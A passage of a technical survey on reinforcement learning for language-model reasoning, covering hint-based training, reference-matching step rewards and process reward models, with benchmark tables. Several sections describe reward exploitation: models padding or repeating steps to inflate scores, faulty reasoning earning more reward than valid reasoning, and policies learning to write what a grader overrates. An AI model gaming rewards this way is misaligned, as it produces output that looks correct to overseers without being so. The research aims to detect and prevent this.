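AdaBack beats reinforcement learning on the base model in every case, sometimes by a large margin, but that baseline doesn't use the worked solutions. SFT followed by reinforcement learning does use them, and it achieves most of the same improvement. With the 3B model, AdaBack on the base model scores 6.5 points higher than SFT followed by reinforcement learning on joined pairs, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 1.5 lower in base 7. Running SFT before AdaBack helps the 1B model on every dataset, most of all in base 7, where it scores 10 points more than with SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning, but the results with the 3B model are mixed.

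R3 also does much better here than on the parity task. It is slightly ahead on GSM8K, whose solutions put each step on its own line, and behind on DeepScaleR, whose solutions are harder to cut cleanly. The table doesn't report the variation between training runs, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

AdaBack brought no gain for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on MATH, or for either the base or instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K. These models soon solved nearly all the training problems without hints. Amani and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data included most problems of this kind.

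### Searching for a useful opening

Later results suggest that easy data was the obstacle in those cases, since hints do help instruction-tuned models on problems they fail. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first lets the model try a problem alone. If all eight rollouts fail, it divides an expert solution into ten parts and reveals the first half. It lengthens the revealed portion if every new rollout fails and shortens it if every one succeeds. Once some rollouts succeed and others fail, it uses that group for the update. AdaBack spreads this search over many passes through the data, while BREAD completes it before the update, which requires extra rollouts.

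Zhang and colleagues also analyze a case in which the expert's steps are too large for the student to copy. Suppose the student starts at position 0, moves one place left or right at random each time, and earns a reward if it reaches position 10,000 within 500,000 moves. The expert gets there in 1,000 jumps of ten places. SFT can't teach the student these jumps, and reinforcement learning from position 0 will almost certainly earn no reward even in $10^{21}$ rollouts. If the student instead starts from the expert's last stop before the goal, then the one before that, and so on, 12 rollouts per stop are enough to complete a route with probability above 99%. Their proof covers a variant of BREAD that memorizes successful routes, so it explains the idea but doesn't guarantee anything for a neural network.

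Some evidence suggests that real solutions can be too hard to imitate. SFT on 1,000 reasoning traces from a much stronger model lowered the MATH score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 49.4% to 42.6%. On NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of mathematics problems with solutions, BREAD raised the 3B version to 64.7%, compared with 53.7% for SFT on all the solutions followed by GRPO and 47.5% for GRPO alone. On MATH, however, BREAD and SFT followed by GRPO scored almost the same, at 84.3% and 84.6%.

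Other methods use simpler rules to choose how much of the solution to reveal. *GHPO* (2025) reveals the first half when the model keeps failing a problem. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reveals 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the solution, and finally the whole solution, which the model has to verify instead of complete. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large commercial model with a similar technique, which attaches the beginning of a reasoning trace to hard queries and reduces these hints on a schedule.

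A fixed-length opening makes problems too easy as the model improves. AdaBack adjusts the length separately for each problem, but Amani and colleagues acknowledge that this works poorly on large datasets, because each problem comes up too rarely for its interval to settle. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) instead pools results across problems. Its controller adjusts one shared length to keep the overall success rate near 50%, where 0-or-1 rewards have the greatest variance. It gives harder problems slightly longer openings and shrinks all openings to nothing by the end of training. On hard mathematics problems, the method reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.6 times with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The training compute was equal, apart from an initial calibration that Beliaev doesn't count.

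A hint can also mislead the model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore has the model attempt each problem with and without the hint, and keeps a hinted answer only if it earns more reward than every unhinted one.

### From hinted problems to unhinted ones

All these methods train the model to continue from text it would rarely write itself. At test time it has only the question, so a model could become good at finishing solutions and still be unable to start one.

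*Reuse your FLOPs*, the paper that introduced PrefixRL, tested this by training only on problems with openings attached. Accuracy rose first on problems with openings of about the trained length, then on those with shorter openings, and eventually on those with none. Transfer from very long openings was much slower, but gains were measurable after 800 steps. The model also did more than copy the openings. On one problem, many openings referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's early continuations used it. Training gradually reduced this share and favored another approach, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations. The same shift occurred when the model worked without an opening.

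The paper also proves that adding hinted problems doesn't change the goal of training. The theorem assumes that the openings come from traces with correct answers and that the model could, with suitable parameters, write all of those traces with certainty. With those parameters, it would score perfectly with and without openings, so whatever maximizes the combined reward also maximizes the reward on the original problems. But training may never reach that maximum, and the theorem doesn't explain why training on hinted problems alone should help.

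Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, suggest that this happens because reasoning models often restate or recheck earlier work. When a model does this with a given opening, it passes through lines of thought that it could also have reached from the question alone, and learns to succeed from there. To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the opening. It then solved more problems with an opening but fewer without one, as the explanation predicts.

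Their own method uses the shortest opening that leads to at least one success and trains on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems. They applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts. When they added easy problems, progress on the hard ones stalled under ordinary reinforcement learning but continued with hints. On competition benchmarks, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 48% to as much as 58%. This comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't isolate what the hints contributed.

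### Where the solutions come from

These methods supervise only part of the reasoning in any one update, but most of them need complete solutions in the dataset. AdaBack can reveal any share of a solution, up to all of it, and methods that work backwards from the answer reveal nearly all of it at first. BREAD needs a solution only when the model fails. Over 300 training steps with the 3B model, it used solutions for 36.7% of NuminaMath-CoT problems and 19.1% of MATH problems. Using fewer solutions would save annotation work only if someone could supply them on demand during training.

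Some methods give the learner a written hint instead of the start of a worked solution. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) gives a language model the question and the final answer and asks it to work out the key insight. This requires no worked solution, but the hint's quality depends on how well that model reconstructs the insight. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints using a reference solution and one of the learner's failed attempts. Training penalizes hints that give away the answer or an important intermediate result.

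PrefixRL can get its solutions from the model itself, by sampling until one attempt at each problem succeeds, which takes many attempts on hard problems. Even counting the compute used for this sampling, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute of SFT on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. It worked about as well when a Llama model was given the openings of solutions written by Qwen.

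Solutions found this way have passed only an answer check, so some may be false positives. For example, if the opening were taken from the faulty pen trace, the model would start from a false line and still be rewarded for answering 54.

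## Scoring selected steps against a reference

Hint methods use a worked solution to start the model's reasoning. A program can also use the solution as a reference, comparing it with some of the steps the model writes on its own. The comparison follows a fixed rule, such as measuring how much the two texts overlap, so it doesn't need a trained grader.

### Rewarding the next action

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, turns each reference solution into a series of one-step exercises. A solution with $N$ steps gives $N-1$ of them. In each one, the model continues from the reference steps so far with a free monologue and then a single step, which the paper calls an action. The reward is the action's similarity to the next reference step:

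$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two texts, and $M$ is the length of the text they share. To compute $M$, the program finds the longest run of text that appears in both, then searches for more shared runs to its left and right. Identical steps score 1, steps with nothing in common score 0, and outputs in the wrong format score −1. GRPO then converts the rewards of eight attempts at the same step into advantages.

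This reward does not depend on the final answer, so the model can learn from a problem that it never finishes. The reward does not depend on the monologue either, but training still changes the monologue because GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a rollout. In the pen problem, the monologue could give 25% of 72 as 20. If the action then gives the correct discount, 18, it earns full reward, and training makes the false line more likely too. *SAPD* (2026), which trains agents on recorded histories, also computes the step reward from only some of the tokens that the update changes.

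The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition-level mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| SFT on R1's final write-ups | 16.3 |
| SFT on the write-ups, then RLVR | 17.4 |
| RLVR | 24.5 |
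| R3 (starting points within the solution) | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole solution at once | 25.9 |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) | 27.6 |
| SRL, then RLVR | 28.3 |

SRL improved the model using these solutions, whereas imitation made it much worse and RLVR left its performance unchanged. The size of SRL's gain is less certain. The seven scores that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* lists for SRL average 26.9%, not 27.6%, which reduces its lead over R3 to 0.3 points. Three of the seven scores come from small contests with a single greedy attempt at each problem, so one more solved problem on the AIME adds 3.3 points. Averaged over 32 attempts, SRL scored higher than RLVR on the 2024 AIME (13.2% against 11.1%) but slightly lower on the other two contests.

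SRL also depended on a filter that discards exercises whose eight rewards are nearly equal. Without it, the average was 24.7%, about the same as before training. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% after SRL followed by RLVR, compared with 17.7% after RLVR alone and 16.4% before training.

For a software agent, the action is the command it sends to the computer. The paper cut 5,000 successful sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on them. When told which files to edit, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the real programming issues in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, an SFT model trained from the same base, fixed 8.4%. That model dates from 2024 and learned from different demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

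*DeepTool* (He, Ding et al., 2026) applies the same similarity rule to a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running code. It scores the code and the final answer but not the thoughts that precede them. After SFT, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH500 and from 20.4% to 28.6% on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. On AMC23, another contest, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. The main comparison doesn't include a run that starts from the same SFT model and scores only the final answer, so some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general.

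### A valid route that scores badly

Text overlap rewards the reference's wording and its choice of route along with its correctness. The second line of the pen solution is "36 pens at 2 dollars cost 72 dollars". Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this step. Six match the reference exactly, one gets the multiplication wrong, and one takes the equally valid route of discounting the price of each pen. Counting whole words, the scores are:

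| The model's step | Correct | Similarity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 pens at 2 dollars cost 72 dollars | Yes | 1.00 | +0.46 |
| 36 pens at 2 dollars cost 74 dollars | No | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 25% off 2 dollars is 1.50 dollars a pen | Yes | 0.35 | −2.60 |

The valid alternative gets about 19 times the penalty of the arithmetic error. SFT also pushes a model toward the reference's method, but only by making that method more probable, whereas GRPO here directly penalizes a correct step the model generated.

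SRL can reduce the problem by adding the title of the next reference step to the exercise. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* reports that this improved results further. During training, a title such as "Find the full price" would lead the model to the reference's second line. At test time, the model would have to choose a route without the title.

Other measures of overlap can miss errors altogether. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tried scoring traces by the share of distinct tokens they have in common with a reference. This measure treats "72 minus 18 is 54" and "18 minus 72 is 54" as identical. The paper notes that the score doesn't check the logic connecting the terms, and found it less effective than a reward based on paths through a database of medical facts.

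A model can also raise its similarity score by repeating itself. In long agent tasks, retries and routine navigation often resemble reference steps without bringing the agent closer to the goal. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore gives a step credit only if it matches a point in the reference later than every point already credited. A model that wrote "3 boxes of 12 make 36 pens" five times would earn credit for it only once.

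*StructReward* (2026), a method for problems with images, counts steps that match the reference only when the final answer is right. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for its format. A right answer in the correct format gets 0.35 with no matching steps and about 1.21 with a full match and a consistent ending. This stops partial matches from making up for a wrong answer, but a correct solution whose steps don't match the reference still gets less than a third of the full reward.

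In some domains, a program can check a step without a reference sequence of steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic solver on puzzles. It rewards new deductions that agree with the puzzle's solution and lowers the reward for contradictions. Models can earn credit for the same deductions made in different orders. Everyday word problems rarely come in a form that such a solver can process.

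### Restoring hidden and shuffled steps

Another way to avoid penalizing alternative routes is to show the model most of the reference solution, so that the route is already settled. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, do this in a method called MR-RLVR. It has two kinds of exercise:

- The program hides formulas, steps or theorem names, and the model fills them in. The reward is the average match over a random selection of the gaps. On the pen problem, the model might see "36 pens at 2 dollars cost [gap]" and, further down, "25% of [gap] is 18".
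- The program shuffles the steps and the model puts them back in order. The reward is the share of steps in the right position.

This first stage can use mathematical proofs, which have no single answer to check. The model then trains on ordinary problems with a reward only for the final answer.

Both exercises have weaknesses. A gap may be easier to fill from the text after it than from the text before it. In the example, the model could work back from 18 to 72, but it has no later text to use when it solves a problem itself. The ordering reward can be zero for a near miss. If the model moves the first pen step to the end and keeps the rest in sequence, every step is in the wrong position. The reward can also penalize a valid order. In the alternative solution, the model can calculate the number of pens and the discounted price per pen in either order, but swapping them leaves only one of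 the three steps in its reference position.

Wang, Gao and Ke drew the exercises from proofs and calculations. The first stage used 20,000 examples, and the second used 5,000 calculation problems. They used DeepSeek-R1 to choose the gaps and divide the solutions into steps. The baseline was GRPO with a reward based only on the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over 64 samples.

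| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B: GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B: MR-RLVR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: MR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| AMC23 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| MATH500 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 78.1 | 78.5 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 9.86% relative to the baseline scores. In percentage points, the average gain is about 2.2 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. The largest relative gain, 36%, is the rise from 2.0% to 2.8% on the 2025 AIME. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 17.3% to 15.4%.

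When the second stage used only 1,000 problems, the distilled model solved the same share of the 2024 AIME in one attempt after either method. With eight attempts, it solved 31.8% after MR-RLVR and 28.7% after GRPO. This may mean the exercises led the model to try a wider range of approaches. However, MR-RLVR also had an extra training stage and access to worked solutions. A fairer test would give the baseline the same solutions, for example through SFT.

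### Checking claims instead of matching text

For some tasks, a program can check what a step claims instead of how closely its text resembles a reference. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call their version verifiable process supervision (VPS). They first use SFT on artificial traces to teach the model a fixed layout, so that simple text patterns can find each claim. During reinforcement learning, a program extracts the claims and scores each type $k$ from 0 to 1. The total reward is

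$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k$$

Here $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the required format and $R_{\text{acc}}$ the final answer, $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$, and $\lambda$, set to 1, balances reasoning against accuracy. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and depend on how well the model is doing. Let $\mu_k$ be a running average of its score on claims of type $k$. The weight before adjustment is

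$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp\big((1-\mu_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((1-\mu_j)/\tau\big)}$$

A lower value of $\tau$ puts more of the weight on the types of claim where the model scores lowest. With $\tau = 1$ and average scores of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 on three types of claim, the weights are about 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49. The program then raises any weight below a minimum and rescales them all, so training never drops a type of claim completely.

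The main test was chess. The model analyzes several moves, then chooses one. For each move, it outputs whether the move captures a piece or gives check, an estimated chance of winning, and a prediction of how play would continue. The chess program Stockfish supplies the correct values in advance. An estimated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's value, and credit falls steadily to zero at an error of 10 points. The model also gets credit for choosing the move it gave the highest win rate.

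Kim and colleagues ran a second test on GSM8K, where the program checks whether each calculation gives the stated result and whether the final answer matches the trace's conclusion. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on chess and Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. All figures are percentages except the win-rate error, which is in percentage points.

| Measure | SFT | SFT, then answer-only GRPO | VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
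| Chess: best move found | 21.2 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Chess: win-rate error | 31.0 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Chess: choice agrees with analysis | 96.1 | 72.1 | 97.8 |
| GSM8K: correct answers | 44.6 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| GSM8K: correct calculations | 63.8 | 65.8 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K: answer agrees with trace | 82.1 | 62.1 | 88.9 |

VPS and answer-only reward gave nearly the same accuracy, but VPS produced much better traces on every measure in the table. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answer-only training cut agreement between the analysis and the chosen move from 97.8% to 31.2%, while VPS raised it slightly to 98.5%. After answer-only training, Qwen3-4B had a win-rate error of 100 points and an agreement of zero. Because a missing estimate counts as a 100-point error, the model had probably stopped giving estimates rather than started giving absurd ones.

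VPS trains directly on most of these measures, so improvement on them is expected, and two other tests are more informative. In the first, three language models rated chess traces for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At equal accuracy, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.42 out of 5 after VPS and 2.58 after answer-only training without SFT, though the fixed layout may account for part of the gap. In the second, Kim and colleagues changed the order of the win rates in a trace before the model chose its move. The model chose a different move in 94% of positions after VPS and 42% after SFT plus answer-only training, so the VPS model relied more on what it had written.

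On the pen problem, a calculation check gives the alternative route full marks, because 36 times 1.50 is 54. It also rejects both false lines of the faulty trace. But it accepts true calculations that are irrelevant, such as "36 plus 2 is 38", which makes no sense here because it adds a number of pens to a price. The chess checks test more of what a step means, but they require an engine that can already supply the right values.

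### Step and answer rewards on GSM8K

VPS left accuracy almost unchanged, but a smaller comparison found a large effect. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. The step reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The answer reward is 1 or 0. Mixed rewards combine the two:

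$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Accuracy is measured on all 1,319 test questions. The trace measures come from 45 questions, 15 each of easy, medium and hard. Valid traces have no contradictions or unsupported jumps. The length difference is measured in steps relative to the reference.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid traces (%) | Steps matching the reference (%) | Length difference |
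|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 56 | 79 | 3.00 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 | 64 | 6.49 |
| 90% steps | 61.1 | 60 | 84 | 3.49 |
| 50% steps | 57.4 | – | – | – |
| 10% steps | 49.3 | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 | 77 | 3.64 |

The step reward beat the answer reward by 10 points but produced the worst traces measured. The paper's abstract claims the opposite, that step reward gave more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but in the table only the 90% mixture did. Oddly, the model rewarded for matching steps matched fewer of them after training than before, though 45 questions are too few to settle why.

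Each condition had only one training run, and Palandye and colleagues call the 10-point gap indicative, not statistically confirmed. The drop at 10% steps could as easily be noise as the conflict between rewards that they suggest. The untrained model scored 33.1% without writing out any reasoning, so part of every gain may come from the change of format. Kim and colleagues used a model of similar size on the same dataset and found a difference of only 0.3 points between answer-only training and VPS. They checked calculations instead of matching them to a reference, so the two results don't directly conflict, but together they give little reason to expect a 10-point gain in general.

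The step reward also depends on the answer, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces it. Suppose a step counts as a match when its result appears anywhere in the reference. The faulty pen trace has results of 36, 72, 20 and 54, so three of its four steps match and it scores 0.75. The valid alternative has results of 36, 1.50 and 54, so two of its three steps match and it scores 0.67. Both traces earn the full answer reward, so the faulty trace gets a higher total reward than the valid one in every mixture that gives the steps any weight.

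*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried a rule-based step reward that matched the values of intermediate variables, along with scores from a language model and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. Where a plausible reward existed, the version for linear algebra was very different from the one for logical inference.

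## Grading the model's own steps with a trained grader

A fixed rule can check a step only if a program can parse the claim or a reference solution contains it. A process reward model, which needs neither, takes the problem and the trace so far and outputs a number for the latest step, usually the probability that the step is correct. It could give a high score to the pen solution that starts from the discounted price, even if every solution in its training data took the discount off the total. The meaning of the number depends on the training labels, which can come from human annotators, sampled completions of the trace, or only a check of the final answer.

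### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step-level and answer-only training on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter base model. One version imitated the dataset's human-written solutions. The other started from a prompt with five worked examples and trained on its own correct traces, as in STaR, but with 96 samples per problem. The five examples were the only written solutions it used.

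At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained grader chose among them. For each model, human raters then checked 200 solutions that had correct answers. The table's last column shows the share of these that contained a wrong step (false positives).

| Training | Choice among samples | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with a wrong step (%) |
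|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Answers only | Answer-labelled grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Answer-labelled grader | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-labelled grader | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Solutions picked by the answer-labelled grader | Answer-labelled grader | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Without a grader, the two models gave wrong answers about equally often, but the answer-only model made more reasoning errors in solutions that reached the correct answer. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Both raters found errors in 7.9% of these solutions from the answer-only model and 4.8% from the other model. At least one rater found errors in 31.7% and 18.0%, respectively.

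Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions to train the step-labelled grader. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. The answer-labelled grader also scored every step, but each step's label was whether the whole solution had reached the right answer.

The answer-labelled grader cut reasoning errors almost as much as the step-labelled one. Its scores agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with answer labels, the kind it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result. The step-labelled grader started from the answer-labelled grader's parameters, so the difference between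 them shows only what the 1,560 marked solutions added.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, whose problems are much harder. Human labellers marked steps from a GPT-4-based model as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the labellers' time, the researchers chose solutions that had wrong answers but that the current grader scored highly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

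The grader's score for a whole solution is the product of its step probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. Four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, but if one of them falls to 0.2, the product is 0.17. Picking the highest-scoring solution from a pool of up to 1,860 gave the correct answer to 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the same method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an answer-labelled grader and 61.3% for majority voting.

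Those two graders were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large step-labelled grader replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on whole-solution labels at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large grader than from an answer check, which passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

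All of these results come from using a grader to choose among samples from a fixed model. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train that model with reinforcement learning. A grader that chooses well among samples can still work poorly as a reward, because a model in training can learn to write whatever the grader overrates.

### Labels from sampled completions

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaces the annotators with extra sampling. After each step of a trace, a model writes several completions and a program checks their answers. Math-Shepherd uses the share of correct answers to estimate how good the step was.

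Suppose the model has written the first two lines of the pen solution, and 6 of 8 completions from there reach 54. It then writes "25% of 72 is 20", and only 1 of 8 completions reaches 54. A method that compares success rates before and after the step would mark it as bad, because the rate fell from 75% to 12.5%. But a common version accepts any step from which at least one completion succeeds, so it would accept this one.

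Eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate after a step. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 75%, there is an 11% chance that four or fewer of the eight succeed. More completions would reduce the noise, but eight per step already means 120 completions for a 15-step trace.

The main weakness of these labels is that they measure how useful a step is, not whether it is valid, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. A model that usually rechecks its arithmetic might notice the mistake after the same false line and still reach 54 in 6 of 8 completions. The false line would score as high as a true one. Correct steps can also score badly. If the model can't finish a problem from any point, every step in the solution gets zero.

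The weakness shows when graders have to find errors. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a grader can't do well by approving everything. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter grader trained on Math-Shepherd labels scores 28.9, while one of the same size trained on human labels from PRM800K scores 56.5. The two training sets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

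### The advantage as a step score

Rewarding steps for their usefulness makes sense if the goal is only to raise the success rate. Jia and colleagues, who proved the equivalence theorem for outcome and step-level rewards, also studied scores derived from sampled completions and showed that the right score for a step is its advantage, the change it makes to the success rate.

Let $v_t$ be the chance that a fixed model, used only to complete traces, succeeds after step $t$, and let $v_0$ be its chance from the question alone. For a written trace with a reward only at the end, the advantage of step $t$ is $v_t - v_{t-1}$. The last value, $v_T$, is the final reward $r$, which is 1 or 0. When the advantages are added up, all the values in between cancel:

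$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_t - v_{t-1}) = r - v_0$$

Every attempt at a question has the same $v_0$, so a policy that maximises the expected total of its step scores also maximises its accuracy. In practice the scores are estimates, and Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss of accuracy, which grows with trace length and estimation error.

The faulty pen trace shows what this reward does to individual steps. The success rates here are invented.

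| Line | Success rate after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (Question alone) | 0.500 | – |
| 3 boxes of 12 make 36 pens | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| 36 pens at 2 dollars cost 72 dollars | 0.750 | +0.125 |
| 25% of 72 is 20 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| 72 minus 20 is 54 | 1.000 | +0.875 |

The advantages add up to 0.5, as the formula requires. The first false line gets a heavy penalty, but the second false line gets the largest bonus in the trace because it happens to cancel the error. So although advantages are a sound way to reward reaching right answers, they don't reliably show whether a step is true.

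Raw success rates don't even have the first of these properties. Jia and colleagues construct a problem where the policy with the highest total of raw success rates has an expected reward at least a third of a point below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that writes text can easily exploit such scores by padding. The success rate after the second pen line is 0.75. If the model restates that line and the rate stays the same, it gets another 0.75 under the raw score but nothing under the advantage.

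The theorem holds for any completing model, but some are more useful. If the completing model almost never succeeds, $v_t$ stays near zero until the answer appears, and the step scores add almost nothing to an answer check. They also add almost nothing if the model recovers from nearly every mistake, because $v_t$ then stays close to 1 until the end.

### A grader that learns about steps from verdicts

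Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), which Fan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains a grader without human step labels or sampled completions. The grader reads a problem and a finished solution, reasons about the solution in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the outcome. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Nothing checks the step labels, but under GRPO a right verdict also reinforces the reasoning and labels that came before it. If finding the faulty step helps the grader reach the right verdict, training makes it better at finding faulty steps.

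Fan and colleagues support this idea with a bound from information theory. Let $Z$ be the grader's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true verdict, and $R$ what the grader's network has computed before it starts to reason. If the grader's verdicts are wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning contains about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before any reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to an error rate of $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the first term is 1 bit, as with a coin toss, the grader is wrong 5% of the time, and the third term is 0.1 bits. The reasoning then contains at least 0.61 bits about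 the step labels.

The bound can never exceed one bit, because the verdict is yes or no, but identifying the first wrong step among 15, or reporting that there is none, can take four bits. A grader could also satisfy the bound without checking any steps, by solving the problem again and comparing the answers. The evidence that TIPS learns to judge steps therefore has to come from experiments.

The table gives the average F1 scores on ProcessBench that Fan and colleagues report. Graders with no training labels received only instructions to check the steps.

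| Grader | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 answer labels | 41.5 |
| SCAN, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Sampled completions | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3,200 answer labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled completions and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,200 answer labels | 85.2 |
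| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

TIPS used only 3,200 labelled solutions to train a 4-billion-parameter model, which found errors better than the best step-labelled grader in the comparison, a model 18 times as large. The larger grader is also older, so part of its deficit may come from its base model. The comparison with SCAN, a refined version of the sampling approach, is fairer because both methods start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. TIPS scored 16 points higher than SCAN, which scored slightly lower than Qwen3-4B-Instruct with no further training. ImplicitPRM also learns from answer labels, but it doesn't write out any reasoning. When Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from TIPS, training improved its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

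However, a grader with accurate verdicts can still label steps poorly. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts improved quickly, but the ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think this model learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't have this problem. To guard against the decline without using step labels, they suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the grader's responses start to shorten.

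False positives, where faulty steps lead to a correct answer, are another weak point. If an answer check supplies the true verdict, a grader that rejects the faulty pen trace because of its false lines loses the reward. To earn it, the grader would have to call the steps invalid and the outcome correct, and few training examples encourage that combination.

The method also depends on step errors causing failure. On an agent benchmark, TIPS raised accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. Agents often fail because they leave out an action or gather too little evidence, so there may be no invalid step to find.

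TIPS helped much less when the grader chose among finished solutions. Given eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking chose a correct one 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% after. Majority voting was correct 67.8% of the time. Neither test measures how well a policy would learn from the grader's scores.

### When the policy trains on the scores

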